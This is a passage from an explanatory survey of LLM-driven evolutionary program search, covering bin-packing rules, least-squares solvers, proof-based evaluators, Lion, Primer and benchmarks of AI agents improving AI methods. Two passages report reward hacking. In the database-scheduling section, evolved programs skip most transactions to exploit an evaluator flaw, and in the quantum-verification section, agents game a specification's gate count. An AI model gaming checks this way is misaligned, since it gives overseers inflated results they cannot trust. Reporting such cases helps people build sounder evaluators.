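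Both methods produced 200 programs, but independent sampling probably used fewer tokens. Luck may also have played a part. On one type of data, two evolutionary runs of 100 programs each did worse than 200 independent samples, which would be surprising if evolution were consistently better. The prompt and starting program made a bigger difference than the search method. When independent sampling began from a basic program with less guidance, it didn't improve on that program.

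### The case for full evolutionary search

Defenders of evolutionary search can reply that these experiments stop too early. The token comparison ended when the independent samples ran out, at about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' total tokens. By then, doubling the number of samples improved the best score by 0 to 3.6 percent, depending on the task, while the evolutionary searches were still improving. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds. FunSearch's runs were far longer, with millions of programs each, and it did much worse when its prompts didn't include programs it had already found.

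Gideoni and colleagues think their results probably hold for much larger budgets. They cite later work on proving open mathematical theorems, in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve and each experiment cost hundreds of dollars. That is still well below the estimated cost of FunSearch's 140 cap-set runs.

The choice of problems may also favor simple methods. If a few hundred fresh programs are enough to get close to the best possible score, no search method can do much better. Evolution can show an advantage only on problems that leave a lot of room for improvement, such as the Heilbronn problem, and these may matter most for discovery.

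A search that keeps only its best program may abandon an approach that scores badly at first but would eventually overtake the others. *MadEvolve* (2026) argues that keeping a varied set of programs helps to find such unexpected solutions.

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) offers some evidence that a better search may partly replace a better model. LEVI starts with deliberately different programs and keeps the best of each type. A small model makes about 90 percent of the edits, and a larger one occasionally proposes a new approach. LEVI got the best score on six of seven computer-systems tasks and cost $4.50 to $12.50 per task, compared with $15 to $30 for published runs of other evolutionary systems that used stronger models.

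In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model describe the idea behind each program, grouped the programs by idea and used ideas from different groups to prompt new ones. Adding this to existing evolutionary systems improved scores on four systems tasks by 20.6 percent on average, with three runs of 100 steps per setting. The best run on Prism scored three times as high as before. A jump that large needs checking, because in 22 of the token study's 120 Prism runs, the best program failed a check on how much of the work it did.

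Neither study settles the dispute with Beck and colleagues, who found variety unnecessary on three mathematical problems. Systems tasks may allow a wider range of approaches than circle packing does. A fair test would compare independent sampling, repeated editing of the best program and keeping a varied store of programs, with the same model and number of tokens for each, on runs as long as FunSearch's.

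## Do discovered algorithms work beyond their tests?

Discovered algorithms usually keep working on new inputs of the kind used to select them, and some do better on larger ones. They often fail on different kinds of data. One of FunSearch's packing rules used 0.7 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum on data like that used to select it, but more than twice the minimum on other data. A mathematical proof can show that an algorithm has a certain property for every input, but it covers only the exact property that someone wrote down.

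### What can change

An algorithm generalizes if it works on cases that weren't used to select it. Suppose a search selects a rule for loading parcels into vans by trying it on five days of orders. A company could use the rule on other days, on much busier days, or on orders with a different mix of parcel sizes. If the search rewarded speed, as AlphaDev's did, running the algorithm on another processor is also a new case. Someone could also try the rule on a different problem, such as scheduling. Researchers who test an idea on a small AI model before using it on a large one rely on the idea generalizing to larger sizes.

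A search method can be general even if the algorithms it finds are not. FunSearch found both cap sets and packing rules, but none of its packing rules can build a cap set. When a rule fails on new data, engineers can rerun the search on that data if they have an evaluator for it.

### What FunSearch's packing rules do

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each item into a bin before seeing the next. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. A standard method, Best-Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it.

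FunSearch evolved bin-packing rules that score the bins for each new item. It evolved one of these rules on 20 lists of 120 items, with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what this rule does. If an item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the rule picks one of the tightest fits. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, or opens a new bin if there is none, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

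Suppose one bin has 50 units free, another has 75, and the next item has size 40. Best-Fit uses the first bin and leaves 10 units, too few for any later item because the smallest has size 20. FunSearch's rule uses the second bin and leaves 35 units, enough for another item.

This strategy keeps more bins partly empty, so it helps only if enough items arrive to fill them. In Herrmann and Pallez's tests, the rule used 2 percent fewer bins than Best-Fit on lists of 500 items, but did worse on lists of fewer than 90.

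FunSearch selected another rule on five lists of 5,000 items, with bins that hold 100. The item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that here peaks near 40. This rule is much harder to understand. It computes a score for each bin from a formula and then subtracts the score of the neighboring bin. Herrmann and Pallez couldn't tell from the code what the rule would do, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared its choices with those of a standard method. Roughly, the rule puts each item in a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the emptiest bin that would have more than about 20 units left, although the number 20 isn't in the code. If no bin qualifies, it opens a new one.

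Both rules work well on longer lists of the same kind. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. The figures come from *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025).

| Item sizes | Items per list | Best-Fit | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 (as in selection) | 5.81% | 5.30% |
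| Uniform | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 1,000 | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| Weibull | 5,000 (as in selection) | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.00% | 0.37% |

The advantage grows with the length of the list, even beyond the lengths used in selection. The Weibull rule is weaker on lists shorter than those used to select it.

### The same rules on other data

Sim and colleagues then tested ten packing rules on 6,064 lists from 12 other datasets. Five came from searches with language models, and the other five were human designs from decades earlier. Best-Fit came first overall, using 5.85 percent more bins than the minimum on average. FunSearch's uniform rule came second, although it did not win outright on any dataset.

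FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on all 12 datasets and used 113 percent more bins than the minimum on average. One of those datasets also has Weibull item sizes, but with different settings. A rule from another language-model search, also selected on Weibull data, was the best of the ten rules on that dataset, so a rule can carry over to a related distribution.

The uniform rule fails on some data that is easy to construct. If every item has size 1, the rule stops filling a bin of capacity 150 once it holds 128 items, because the next item would leave 21 units. It therefore uses about 17 percent more bins than Best-Fit, which fills every bin completely.

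The rule also depends on the units of measurement. Doubling the size of every item and bin leaves the problem essentially the same, and Best-Fit makes the same choices. But a gap of 5 units, which the rule accepts, becomes a gap of 10, which it avoids. Bin capacities in the 12 datasets ranged from 50 to 1.5 million. In the largest bins, almost any placement leaves more than 21 units, so the rule nearly always takes the first bin with room. This is First-Fit, a good standard method, which may be why the uniform rule held up better than the others.

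Rankings depend heavily on the test data. Another FunSearch rule for uniform sizes came eighth on the 12 datasets. Sim and colleagues also created new lists of items sized 20 to 100, the range used to select that rule. On lists where another rule did best, the FunSearch rule came within 1 percent of the best result more often than any of its rivals.

A specialized rule can still be the right choice for a warehouse whose orders rarely change. But the owner needs to know when the orders have changed too much for the rule to work well, and that is hard to judge if nobody understands the rule.

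### Were the rules new?

Herrmann and Pallez turned the idea behind both rules into a simpler rule with two thresholds. It accepts a tight fit if the gap is below the first threshold. Otherwise it uses a standard method, but only on bins that would have more space left than the second threshold. With suitable thresholds, it used 0.71 percent fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the uniform data and 0.12 percent fewer on the Weibull data. They could find the thresholds in minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed about a million programs.

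The two-threshold rule also beat the evolved rules and the standard methods on several other uniform and Weibull distributions. The comparison favors the two-threshold rule, because Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution but left FunSearch's rules unchanged. It still shows that the idea carries over to long lists with few small items, even though the evolved code doesn't.

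The FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, presents the packing rules as improvements for "well-studied distributions of interest". Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on online packing for either distribution. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the program isn't given the distribution, or that sizes start at zero. If sizes are spread evenly from zero to at most half a bin, Best-Fit is close to ideal on long lists. FunSearch's trick works because the data has few or no small items, a case experts don't seem to have studied.

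The two researchers conclude that beating Best-Fit here is weak evidence of mathematical discovery. They admit that knowing a better rule existed probably helped them find theirs. FunSearch gave them a lead they turned into a simpler and more general rule, which is how Romera-Paredes and colleagues had hoped people would use it. The criticism doesn't affect the cap-set result, which beat a record on a problem mathematicians had worked on for decades.

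### Least-squares solvers on unfamiliar data

The least-squares solvers that Pirazzini and Lange found with ShinkaEvolve show a similar pattern, but the cause of their failures is clearer. A least-squares problem can be written as a large table of numbers with one row per observation. Each solver's error had to be within a set margin, usually 0.01 percent, of the smallest possible error, and the search favored faster solvers among those that met this requirement.

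The solvers worked well on problems of other sizes. Pirazzini and Lange selected a solver on particle physics tables of 100,000 rows and tested it on tables of a million rows that the search had never used, where it took half as long as the best standard method. In another test, a solver beat all the standard methods on a range of sizes and on data with different sensitivity to small errors. It also worked when the accuracy target was looser than the one used in selection, but failed when the target was a hundred times stricter.

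One solver uses a random sample of 3,800 of the 30,000 rows to speed up its work on the full problem. This works if information is spread evenly across the rows, as it was in the selection data. If a few rows contain information that no other row has, the sample may miss them.

Pirazzini and Lange ran the solver 15 times on each of eight new kinds of data, four with information spread evenly and four with it concentrated in a few rows. They also repeated the search after replacing two of its ten selection tables with concentrated ones.

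| Test data | Passes, original solver | Passes, solver from the mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Like the original selection data | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Four new kinds, spread evenly | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Four new kinds, concentrated | 0 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

On the concentrated data, the original solver was slower than a standard method, and its worst errors were thousands of times larger than the target allowed. When the solver from the mixed data missed the target, its errors were less than three times the allowed size. On ordinary data, it took about 6 percent longer than the original but was still about a third faster than the standard method. Including two unusual examples therefore made the solver much more robust and only slightly slower, but someone had to know which examples to include.

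A solver can also check its own answer. Another program from the same search calculates an upper limit on its error as it runs. Apart from rounding errors, this limit is valid whichever rows the program samples. If the limit stays too high, the program switches to a slower standard method, so unfamiliar data should make it slower but not less accurate.

The search was more general than any single solver it produced. Pirazzini and Lange started it from the same program for every task and changed little in the instructions except the accuracy target. The resulting solvers matched or beat the standard methods throughout their tests. A typical run took about three hours and cost about $10 in model use. A new solver recovers that cost after between 500 and 70,000 uses, depending on the task and the method it replaces.

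### Exploiting a faulty evaluator

New test data can't reveal a mistake in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared evolutionary systems. One of their tasks was to order database transactions so that they all finish quickly. The evaluator gave each program three workloads of 100 transactions and computed its score as a million divided by one more than the total time.

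Before scoring a schedule, the evaluator checked that it was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100. A schedule containing only transaction 7 therefore passed.

| System | Transactions in its best program's schedules | Total time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

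AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Its score was more than four times any earlier result, which is suspicious enough to make someone check. OpenEvolve's program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. This is more worrying because its score, 13 percent higher than EvoX's, looks like an ordinary improvement.

A search can exploit a mistake in the evaluator by chance. Once it produces one program that benefits from the mistake, selection keeps that program and builds on it. More searching makes this more likely. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs (5 percent) found the one-transaction trick. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 40 percent chance of finding it at least once.

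Both programs would probably have scored just as well on fresh workloads, because skipping transactions always saves time. Testing on new data catches algorithms that fit their test cases too closely, but here the evaluator measured the wrong thing. Once someone notices the problem, it is simple to fix by having the evaluator also reject any schedule that leaves out a transaction.

### Proof as an evaluator

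A proof can cover every input, including those far too large to test, while tests cover only the inputs someone runs. Mathematicians have used proofs to extend results from AlphaEvolve. For one problem, about small sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. According to a passage Wieser (2025) quotes in a forum for the proof-checking program Lean, another AI system then proved the construction correct, and a third wrote the proof in a form Lean could check.

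Proof can also be part of the evaluator, which matters most when tests are impossible. For example, ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs, and today's quantum computers are too small to run the most useful ones. Testing would be difficult even on a bigger quantum computer. *QEDIA* (2026), a paper on verifying quantum programs, points out that measuring a quantum state usually changes it, and that nobody can copy an unknown state to examine it later.

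*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Google DeepMind that uses proofs to score quantum programs. For each task, researchers write a specification in Lean that defines what a correct program must do and how to count the resources it uses. Teams of AI agents then write a program, a claim about its resource use, and proofs of both. A separate checker reruns the proofs outside the agents' workspace and confirms that the agents haven't changed the specification or added assumptions.

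The main measure of resource use is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are especially resource-intensive operations on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an arcsine | over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | over 290 times |
| Simulating energy loss in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
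| Simulating a light-driven reaction | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Finding energies of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

Ordinary testing produced most of the largest gain, which was on the arcsine task. An ordinary computer can simulate some solutions to that task in seconds, so the agents first searched among those and cut resource use to 4.15 × 10^5. The search by proof then cut it by another 11 percent. The three simulations are better evidence that proof helps, because nobody could have tested those programs by running them.

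The specification determines what the proof covers. The fusion result applies only to a simulation with 218 electrons, 216 protons and one alpha particle. A simulation with more particles needs a new proof. For another task, searching a list with several queries at once, the theorem covers every list above a certain length, which no set of tests could do. The new search programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than earlier ones.

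The specification also limits which improvements are possible. The fusion program only has to be correct for arrangements of electrons that physics allows, and it avoids much of its work by using the fact that at most two electrons can occupy the same point. To match the earlier method, the specification for the light-driven reaction also requires correct results for physically impossible arrangements, so a program can't use this kind of shortcut.

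Agents can exploit a flawed specification just as they can a flawed evaluator. Shirobokov and colleagues report that some agents lowered their score by exploiting how the specification counted one type of gate, without improving the program. The proofs were valid, and the researchers had to correct the specification. The score also leaves out how the qubits would be arranged and connected on a real machine. All three simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely to have.

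### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem: all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This seems to rule out any search method that is good in general. The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of candidates and possible scores, and methods that never test the same candidate twice. It measures a method's effort only by the number of candidates tested.

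A small case shows why it is true. Suppose there are three candidates, and each scores either 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign the scores, so there are eight possible problems. Whichever candidate a method tests first scores 1 in four of them. In the other four, whichever candidate it tests next scores 1 in two. Every method therefore finds a 1 within two tests in exactly six of the eight problems. Knowing the first score doesn't help predict the others, so no way of choosing the next candidate can improve on this.

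The theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all of those problems are nothing like real ones. For example, there are about 6 × 10^25 ways to assign scores from 0 to 8 to the 27 sorting networks with three comparators on three channels. In almost all of these, similar networks have unrelated scores. But with the real scores, small improvements always lead to a correct network.

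Many practical problems have structure of this kind. Similar programs often behave similarly, useful parts work in more than one place, and methods that solved old problems often help with new ones. A language model's proposals resemble human code, which helps on problems similar to ones people have worked on. The theorem only requires that the model do worse on other problems, which may never come up.

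The theorem also assumes that a method can learn about a candidate only by scoring it. Real searches can examine the candidates themselves, as Harder's did to rule out sorting networks without testing them. And the theorem doesn't apply to the running time of the algorithms that a search finds. A search that removes an unnecessary step from a program can make it faster on every input.

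## Has automated search improved the way AI is built?

Automated search has made AI cheaper to build, mainly by speeding up calculations engineers were already running. In the clearest case, AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. Searches have also found a few better network designs and training rules, including Lion, which Google has used in its search advertising. Many other discoveries helped small models more than large ones. When researchers asked AI agents to improve existing training methods in 2026, more than half of the submissions left the method itself unchanged.

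### Two ways to save computation

Training improves a neural network's predictions by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. At each step, the network processes some examples and a program measures its error. The program then calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. A rule called the optimizer turns the gradient into changes to the weights.

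A search can make these steps run faster without changing what they calculate, which is an engineering improvement. It can also produce a new learning method by changing the network's design or the optimizer so that the network learns more from the same amount of calculation. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that recursive self-improvement depends mostly on new learning methods, because the chip limits how fast any routine can run.

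### Evolving a learning method from nothing

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested how little a search needs to start with. Each candidate was a program with three parts: one set up the memory, one made predictions and one learned from the correct answers. The search started with empty programs and built these parts from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school.

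Even for fitting a simple linear formula to data, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method, and that was after the researchers had fixed the programs' length and removed all unnecessary operations. Evolution succeeded about five times as often as random search, and its lead grew on harder tasks.

In another test, a small neural network, hidden from the search, produced the correct answers. When the search used one network, evolution copied its weights into the program. When it used 100 networks with different weights, no fixed set of numbers could work for all of them, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network with several layers. The researchers had again restricted the operations to those such a network needs, which was a large hint.

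They then removed the hint and had the search evolve programs that tell two kinds of small image apart. Each run used 10,000 processes for five days. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a simple two-layer network. On full-size images, the best program was right 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.2 percent for the two-layer network.

AutoML-Zero's best program added noise to its inputs, kept its gradients at a fixed length and combined the weights from many training steps. Researchers already knew all of these techniques. The search space also had no practical way to express convolution, which combines neighboring parts of an image and was essential to the best image models. AutoML-Zero therefore gave AI developers nothing new to adopt, but it inspired the search that found the Lion optimizer.

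### Redesigning the Transformer

Nearly all of today's language models use a network design called the Transformer. Its central operation, attention, lets the model combine information from different positions in a text. In 2019 David So and colleagues at Google evolved a version for machine translation, the Evolved Transformer. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) reports that this version combined attention with convolution and did better than attention alone.

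The search was expensive because it trained many candidate networks from scratch. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost at up to $150,000, using 200 of Google's TPU v2 chips. The paper's own search, which adjusts a design gradually instead of evolving a population, cost about $1,250 per run and found slightly better designs in three of four runs.

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a Transformer that took less compute to train as a language model. It built candidate programs from basic operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying matrices. Of the random programs as long as the Transformer, 78 percent couldn't train for more than five minutes, so the researchers started the search from copies of the Transformer.

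The search tried about 25,000 candidates. The goal was the best result after 24 hours of training on one chip, but the search trained each candidate for at most seven hours and stopped weak ones early, so the average training time was about 1.1 hours. The total was the equivalent of roughly three years on a single TPU v2 chip.

Two changes produced most of the gain. Primer squares the output of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns −2, 0.5 and 3 into 0, 0.5 and 3, and squaring then gives 0, 0.25 and 9. Primer also adds to attention a small convolution that mixes the values at each position with those at the two positions before it. Both changes make each training step slower, but the model needs so many fewer steps that training takes less time overall.

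With 500 million weights, Primer matched T5, an earlier Google design, using 4.2 times less computing power. With 1.9 billion weights, it needed about a third as much as a standard Transformer. Primer's changes are new learning methods, and NVIDIA later used one of them, squared ReLU, in its Nemotron-4 models, the largest of which has 340 billion weights. Researchers had studied similar functions before, but So and colleagues believe they were the first to show that squared ReLU helps Transformers.

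### Lion

In 2023 the standard optimizer for large networks was AdamW. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and uses both to calculate how far to move the weight. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used AdamW as the starting program for an evolutionary search.

The search could insert, delete or change a line of the program, using 45 common mathematical functions. The starting point mattered, because the best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW. The evaluator tested each candidate by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The whole search took about 3,000 days of TPU v2 time, or 30 days on 100 chips.

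The program that became Lion contained several useless steps, such as calculating a hyperbolic cosine it never needed. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, a roundabout way to find the number's sign. The researchers removed the useless steps by hand and rewrote the rest as a short rule.

For each weight, Lion keeps one running average, m. If the latest gradient is g, the rule works like this:

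1. Calculate 0.9m + 0.1g.
2. If the result is positive, lower the weight by a fixed amount called the learning rate. If it is negative, raise the weight by the same amount.
3. Replace m with 0.99m + 0.01g.

(Like AdamW, Lion also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.)

Suppose the running average m is 0.02, the latest gradient g is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.0001. The first mixture gives 0.018 − 0.05 = −0.032, so the weight goes up by 0.0001. A gradient of −50 would have moved the weight by the same amount. The second mixture changes the running average to 0.0148. Using two different mixtures lets the weight respond to the latest gradient while the running average changes slowly. Versions that used one mixture for both purposes did worse than AdamW.

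Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average per weight instead of two. Training one image model took at least 16 chips with AdamW but eight with Lion. Lion also raised that model's accuracy from 75.5 to 77.4 percent. When the researchers altered the training images more heavily, a standard way to improve accuracy, the gain shrank to 0.65 percentage points.

Google used Lion in the model that predicts which search ads people will click. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that Lion's all-or-nothing steps can stop some models from settling on good weights. Lion has not become the standard for language models. In 2025, for example, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon, an optimizer that people designed.

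### A rule for learning from rewards

Also in 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported in the journal *Nature* that it had automatically discovered a rule for reinforcement learning. Many copies of an AI system learned to act in different simulated environments. A second learning process adjusted the rule they used, based on how well they learned. The rule is a neural network, so it is harder to read than a short program like Lion.

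The discovered rule beat every existing one on a standard set of Atari video games, and it beat several leading methods on tests that weren't used to discover it. This is probably the strongest example here of a machine-made learning method, because it improved on rules that experts had refined for decades. But the tests used games and similar environments, so they don't show whether the rule would help train a language model.

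### Why gains can vanish on large models

Testing every candidate on a large model would cost too much, so these searches use small models and short training runs. Some gains depend on that small scale. Suppose a new optimizer saves 200 steps early in training. That shortens a 500-step run by 40 percent but a 500,000-step run by only 0.04 percent.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a search that used training runs of only 500 steps. The search found an optimizer that reacts quickly to recent gradients, which the paper suggests may suit short runs. The optimizer also moves weights by the sign of the gradient, as does Lion, which was found by another search. Two searches reaching the same idea is some evidence that it is useful, but it doesn't show that the rest of the new optimizer would work in longer training.

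The benefit of a change can also depend on the size of the network. Primer's search favored making one part of each layer 12 times as wide as the rest, compared with four times in the original Transformer. This helped a lot in models with about 35 million weights, the size used in the search, but less in larger ones. The recommended version of Primer therefore omits it, along with a change that worked only on texts of a fixed length.

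Luck can also make the best of thousands of candidates look better than it is. To reduce this problem, So and colleagues retrained the top 100 candidates before choosing one.

A program can also contain a number that happens to suit the search tasks. Some of AutoML-Zero's programs calculated their learning rate from unrelated values, which gave about the right number on those tasks but could give a bad one on new tasks. The researchers had to find these lines and replace them by hand.

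Chen, Liang and colleagues measured how often their search fitted the small tasks too closely. During each search, they tested its best optimizers on a task about 500 times larger. At some point, scores on the large task started to fall while scores on the small ones kept rising. This happened early in half of 50 runs. Runs in which it happened later tended to find optimizers that worked better at the larger size.

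They therefore tested promising optimizers in stages. A candidate had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger before they tried it on one 100 times larger. This saved computing power, but some of the final tasks were still more than 10,000 times larger than those in the search.

Even gains that grow with model size can disappear in larger tests. On a collection of books, Lion trained a model with 336 million weights 1.5 times as fast as AdamW, and one with 731 million weights twice as fast. Chen, Liang and colleagues then trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a much larger and more varied dataset. The models trained with Lion predicted text no better at any point in training than those trained with Adafactor, another standard optimizer. They scored slightly higher on language tasks, but the researchers consider prediction the more reliable measure and suspect that the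 choice of optimizer matters less when there is a huge amount of good data.

Primer's savings in training compute grew with model size up to 1.9 billion weights, the largest size its developers tested. A trend like this is a good reason to train a larger model, which is the only way to confirm that the gain continues.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve's gains at Google mostly avoided this problem because the evaluator could test candidates under realistic conditions. It timed code on the actual chips and used records from real data centers. Novikov and colleagues reported these results in 2025:

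| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result |
|---|---|
| How Google assigns jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity |
| A matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster on average; 1% less total training time |
| An attention kernel for running a trained model | 32% faster |
| The code just before and after that attention kernel | 15% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed |

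The first result concerns a practical form of bin packing, assigning jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what remains of the other. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula that scores the machines with room for a job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and m of its free memory, the score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m). The job goes to the machine with the highest score, although Google's scheduler also considers other goals.

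Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine. That machine scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine, the job would take half of the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, so that machine scores −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The first machine scores higher because the job would use up its processor capacity and memory evenly.

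The team tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across Google's data centers. Measurements there confirmed the 0.7 percent gain. This is strong evidence, although the formula fits Google's jobs and might not help another company. The formula also helps all of Google's computing, not just AI.

A kernel used to train Gemini multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles. Larger tiles reduce the time spent moving data but may not fit in the chip's fast memory, so the best size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size. The researchers collected matrix shapes from Google's engineers, used half for the search and kept the rest for testing. The rule made the kernel 23 percent faster but reduced total training time by only 1 percent, because the kernel accounts for a small part of it.

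The search also saved people's time. Novikov and colleagues say that it replaced several months of engineering work with days of automated experiments, though Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) gives weeks rather than months for the engineering work.

AlphaEvolve sped up the attention kernel by editing code that a compiler had already optimized and that people rarely change by hand. Experts confirmed that the new version was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues report the speed-up for one setup, but not how much time it saved for the whole model.

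The chip result is the weakest of the five. AlphaEvolve found that a circuit had unnecessary bits, and Google's engineers accepted their removal for an upcoming chip. But other design software later found the same improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve may not have made the final chip any better. The benefit was finding the saving earlier in the design process.

None of these changes affected how Gemini learns. They are engineering savings, and Novikov and colleagues themselves called the gains moderate.

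In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a report on AlphaEvolve's first year. By then Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said that one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into a chip. The report has no figures for how much faster or cheaper the chip became.

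AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 percent. These savings are useful, but the report gives no new figure for the cost of training Gemini.

Some of the results involve changes to AI models, though only specialized ones. For example, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid. The network went from finding a workable plan in 14 percent of cases to finding one in more than 88 percent. The report doesn't describe the change, so it's unclear whether AlphaEvolve found a new learning method or a better way to apply an old one.

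### Can AI agents invent better methods?

Several benchmarks now test whether AI agents can improve AI methods. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared methods designed by agents with the best human methods on six tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running an Opus model. In one version of the test, the agent also received material about existing human methods.

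| Task | Better score | Best human method | Claude Code | Claude Code with human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | Higher | 0.9310 | 0.9355 | 0.9241 |
| Recognizing emotions in text | Higher | 0.5518 | 0.5553 | 0.5635 |
| Classifying scientific papers | Higher | 0.7803 | 0.7458 | 0.7709 |
| Predicting links between proteins | Higher | 0.7655 | 0.6488 | 0.6288 |
| Forecasting an electrical transformer's temperature | Lower | 0.3748 | 0.5047 | 0.5266 |
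| Forecasting weather | Lower | 0.2170 | 0.2518 | 0.2436 |

The agent narrowly beat the human methods on two tasks and lost on the other four, sometimes by a lot. The human references helped on three tasks and hurt on three. A good score doesn't show that the agent invented anything, because it could have combined methods people had already published.

*MLS-Bench* tries to test invention more directly. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent must improve one part of an AI system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at other sizes. Agents were better at tuning than at finding new methods that passed these tests.

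AI4AI-Bench separates tuning from changes to the learning method. Chi and colleagues gave agents ten research projects, each with working code for a different kind of training or model improvement. An agent had four hours on one AI chip to improve the code and could test ideas with a quick, approximate measure. The researchers then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent couldn't access.

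A score of 0.1 means the new code did as well as the original, and 1.0 is a perfect result. On one task, the original code produced a model that solved 17 percent of its test problems. Raising that to 55 percent closes about 46 percent of the gap between 17 and 100 percent, which gives a score of 0.51.

In August 2026, Chi and colleagues published tests of 29 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The average score was 0.166, and the best model, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent made the code worse or produced no usable model. Stronger models have come out since then, so today's best agents may do better.

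The scores are low partly because the scale is very demanding. On one task, a perfect score requires a model that predicts every word of a text with certainty, which is impossible. Most of the gains came from two tasks, solving puzzles and shrinking a language model. Without them, the average falls to about 0.12, barely above the original code's score.

Agents made little progress on the tasks closest to ordinary language-model training. One task was to improve how a small model learned from worked examples of programming. The original code produced a model that solved 12.7 percent of the test problems, and the best submission raised this to 13.8 percent. Each combination attempted each task only once, so a difference this small could be luck.

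Chi and colleagues used a separate language model to classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 altered only things like training time, settings or which version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by giving it different feedback or measuring its errors differently. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models were also more likely to attempt such changes, so the changes may not explain the whole difference.

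More reasoning effort led agents to change how the model learned more often, from 8 percent of submissions at the lowest setting to 64 percent at the highest. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of this increase came from fewer complete failures, since 12 of the 19 submissions that produced no usable model came from the two lowest settings.

The most successful submissions mostly applied known methods in the right place. The puzzle task originally used reinforcement learning, in which the model had to find good moves by trial and error. Several agents instead generated puzzles, labeled each position with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. Five submissions reached a perfect score. Imitation works here only because a program can already find the best moves, so it wouldn't help with problems that nobody knows how to solve.

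In the other high-scoring task, the original code removed the less important weights from a language model in a single pass. One agent changed how to choose which weights to remove, and retrained the smaller model to imitate the original model. The result predicted text far better than the smaller model the original code produced, but the agent had added a training stage to a method designed to work without one. Retraining a small model to imitate a larger one is also a standard technique.

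## Can a search program improve itself?

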